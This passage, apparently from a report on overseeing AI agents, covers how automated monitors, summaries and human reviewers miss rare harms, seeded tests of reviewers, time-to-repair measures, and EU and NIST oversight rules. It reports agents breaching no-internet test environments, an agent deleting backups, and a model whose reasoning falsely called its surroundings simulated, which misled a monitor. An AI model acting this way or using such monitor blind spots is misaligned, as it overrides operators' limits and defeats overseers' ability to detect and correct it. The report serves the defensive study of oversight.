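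Random sampling is a poor way to find rare harm. The three breaches Anthropic disclosed in July occurred in six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000 runs. When harm is this rare, it is far more efficient to search for a specific sign of trouble, such as a web address in a session that was supposed to have no internet access, but somebody has to think of looking for that sign.

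### What a model's summary can leave out

A language model can summarise the whole record in a page within a few minutes, but an accurate summary can still leave out an important detail. For example, "The agent freed disk space by removing old files" would be an accurate summary of a session that deleted a shop's only backups. The risk grows when a model summarises other summaries, because it can't recover details they left out.

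Some of the largest users of agents depend on automated summaries of agent sessions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI companies have published about their internal monitoring. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 session records a week. Other programs filter and summarise these, and people read about 50. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate either the summarising or the human review, so nobody outside the company knows how often this process misses a serious case.

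Summaries can also repeat an agent's own false account of what it was doing. Anthropic ran new monitors, which read the model's reasoning, over the records of the three main breaches. They caught two but missed the one that worried the company most. In that case, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at risk.

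People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to operational failures, partly because the models' reasoning referred to the real internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. An engineer reviewing a record should therefore read the commands and results before the explanations. A summarising model could use only the commands and results.

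An ordinary program can list every deletion, permission change, new account and outgoing transfer, so that the engineer can check the summary against the list. If the list contains 40 deletions and the summary mentions only "some tidying up", the engineer knows to examine the deletions.

### Measuring the reviewers

Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. The team would track how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each decision, how often reviewers escalate a request or override the agent, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

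The source gives no figure for the maximum number of approvals an hour. Suppose a team sets it at 60, and three agents each send 30 requests an hour. Pausing one agent brings the load down from 90 to 60. To test whether 60 is a sensible limit, the team could vary the load and see at what level reviewers start to miss more errors planted as a test.

Most of these measures mean little on their own. An override rate of 1% could come from a reliable agent or an inattentive reviewer. Very short decision times are more informative, since nobody reads a 40-line script in two seconds, but a five-minute decision may only mean that the engineer left the desk. Setting a target for either measure would probably make it less informative, because reviewers could meet the target by refusing harmless commands or leaving prompts open.

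Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how long a problem lasts by adding the time from the agent's action to an alert, from the alert to the start of a person's review, and from there to the repair. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. A team that recorded only how quickly its staff responded would have reported three minutes and missed most of the delay. An agent running 20 commands a minute would run 3,360 commands between the first action and the stop, 3,000 of them after the review began.

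A sudden burst of alerts would lengthen the wait. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that clearing 5,000 alerts at 50 a week would take years (about 100 weeks), though they accept that people could work faster in an emergency. A bigger gap is that measuring the wait from the alert leaves out harm that triggers no alert. For the January breach, the first delay alone was more than six months. The team should therefore measure from the harmful command and include problems that customers report or later searches find.

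| Measure | What evidence exists |
|---|---|
| Maximum load per reviewer | Proposed, with no trial results |
| Approvals per hour | Easy to count, but untested as a control |
| Time per decision | Yan measured about 8 seconds in an experiment, but nobody has tested it as a control |
| Override rate | Anthropic's usage data gives 3% for prompts, but untested as a control |
| Seeded errors | Tried on 1,053 people answering prompts, but not, in any published test, on people who review a monitor's alerts |
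| Time from action to repair | Proposed as a standard measure, with one detailed case from OpenAI |
| Reconstructing a session | Proposed, with no trial results |

### Running a seeded test

A seeded test inserts a harmless imitation of a dangerous command to see whether the reviewer catches it. Other fields already use similar tests. Pistillo and colleagues cite the US Transportation Security Administration, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

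Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested the automated reviewers of both Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, so they have an interest in recommending more such tests. Companies have tested the monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues are still right that the staff who handle the alerts can fail too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

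For the shop, the team could add fake commands to the engineer's copy of the log, where they can't run on the server. Some should be obvious, such as deleting the customer database, and others should differ from a correct command by only one directory name. The team should keep a separate list of the fake commands and show it to the engineer as soon as they have answered, so that no one tries to restore a database that was never deleted.

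If the engineer catches 3 of 20, the catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the team then changes its log display and the engineer catches 6 of 20, the team can't conclude that the new display helped, because chance could easily account for the difference.

Showing that reviewers are good takes many more tests. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching n imitations in a row would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Supporting a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence therefore takes 59 catches without a miss. If the reviewers miss one, the engineer would need 92 catches out of 93.

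If one command in every 100 is an imitation, the engineer has to read 5,900 commands to complete 59 tests, which takes about 25 hours. At one in 1,000, it takes about 246 hours. The team could save time by inserting imitations more often, but an engineer who sees one every few minutes will probably read more carefully than usual. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real performance anyway, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one.

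Testing only the reviewers also leaves out the dangerous commands that never reach them. Suppose a team adds 100 imitation dangerous commands to its full logs. The monitor flags 83, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of those, or about eight. A random 5% sample of the unflagged commands would include about one of the other 17, and the reviewer would probably overlook it. Together, the monitor and reviewers miss about 25 of the 100, compared with 17 for the monitor alone. Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting this combined miss rate. The team should also record whether the monitor or a reviewer missed each command, since a better monitor would not stop reviewers from dismissing commands it had flagged.

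A team that has had a real incident can instead replay the record of it, as Anthropic did with its new monitors. Reid and colleagues suggest also replaying near misses to people. Reviewers would first judge the old cases with plenty of time, and the team would then compare those answers with what people catch under a normal workload. The comparison shows how much the workload affects what people catch, but only for kinds of failure the team already knows about.

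### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to monitor the system, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

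Many agents fall outside these rules. A system counts as high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products or serves a listed purpose, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that repairs an online shop's server probably does neither.

Even for a high-risk agent, the EU AI Act places only light duties on the company using it. The company must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe, and suspend it if certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly require the company to implement the provider's oversight measures. The company must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If Anthropic had kept its test records for only six months, it would have lost the record of the January breach by August.

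Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the controls Article 14 relies on will work for agents. If a kill switch is meant to shut a system down after certain events, someone has to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in unfamiliar situations. A rollback requires a known safe state to return to, and an agent's actions may be irreversible.

The first objection applies most strongly to automatic switches. An engineer can press a stop button without having predicted the problem, but must notice it first, and nobody noticed Anthropic's breaches while they were happening. The strength of the objection to rollbacks depends on the harm. Lemkin and Grigorev both recovered their databases, but a rollback can't retrieve customer records that have been copied. Stopping quickly may also conflict with Article 14's requirement of a safe state, for example when the shop's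 agent has moved half of the orders to a new table.

Session audit, a control in NIST's catalogue, requires an organisation to be able to record, view or log the content of a user's session in circumstances it chooses, and to take legal advice on how to do so. NIST doesn't include the control in any of its standard baselines, so an organisation has to choose to add it. The control was written for people's sessions. A team could apply it to an agent by recording the commands and results in full, but the recording would not show whether anyone had reviewed them.

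Newer guidance deals with agents directly but has less force. The Australian government commissioned the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, but the report states that its publication doesn't commit the government to any course of action. Pistillo and colleagues want a US standards body to develop reporting rules under which leading AI companies would disclose how many deliberately planted flaws get past their monitors and staff, and how long repairs take. For now, an organization that wants those figures for its own agent has to collect them itself.
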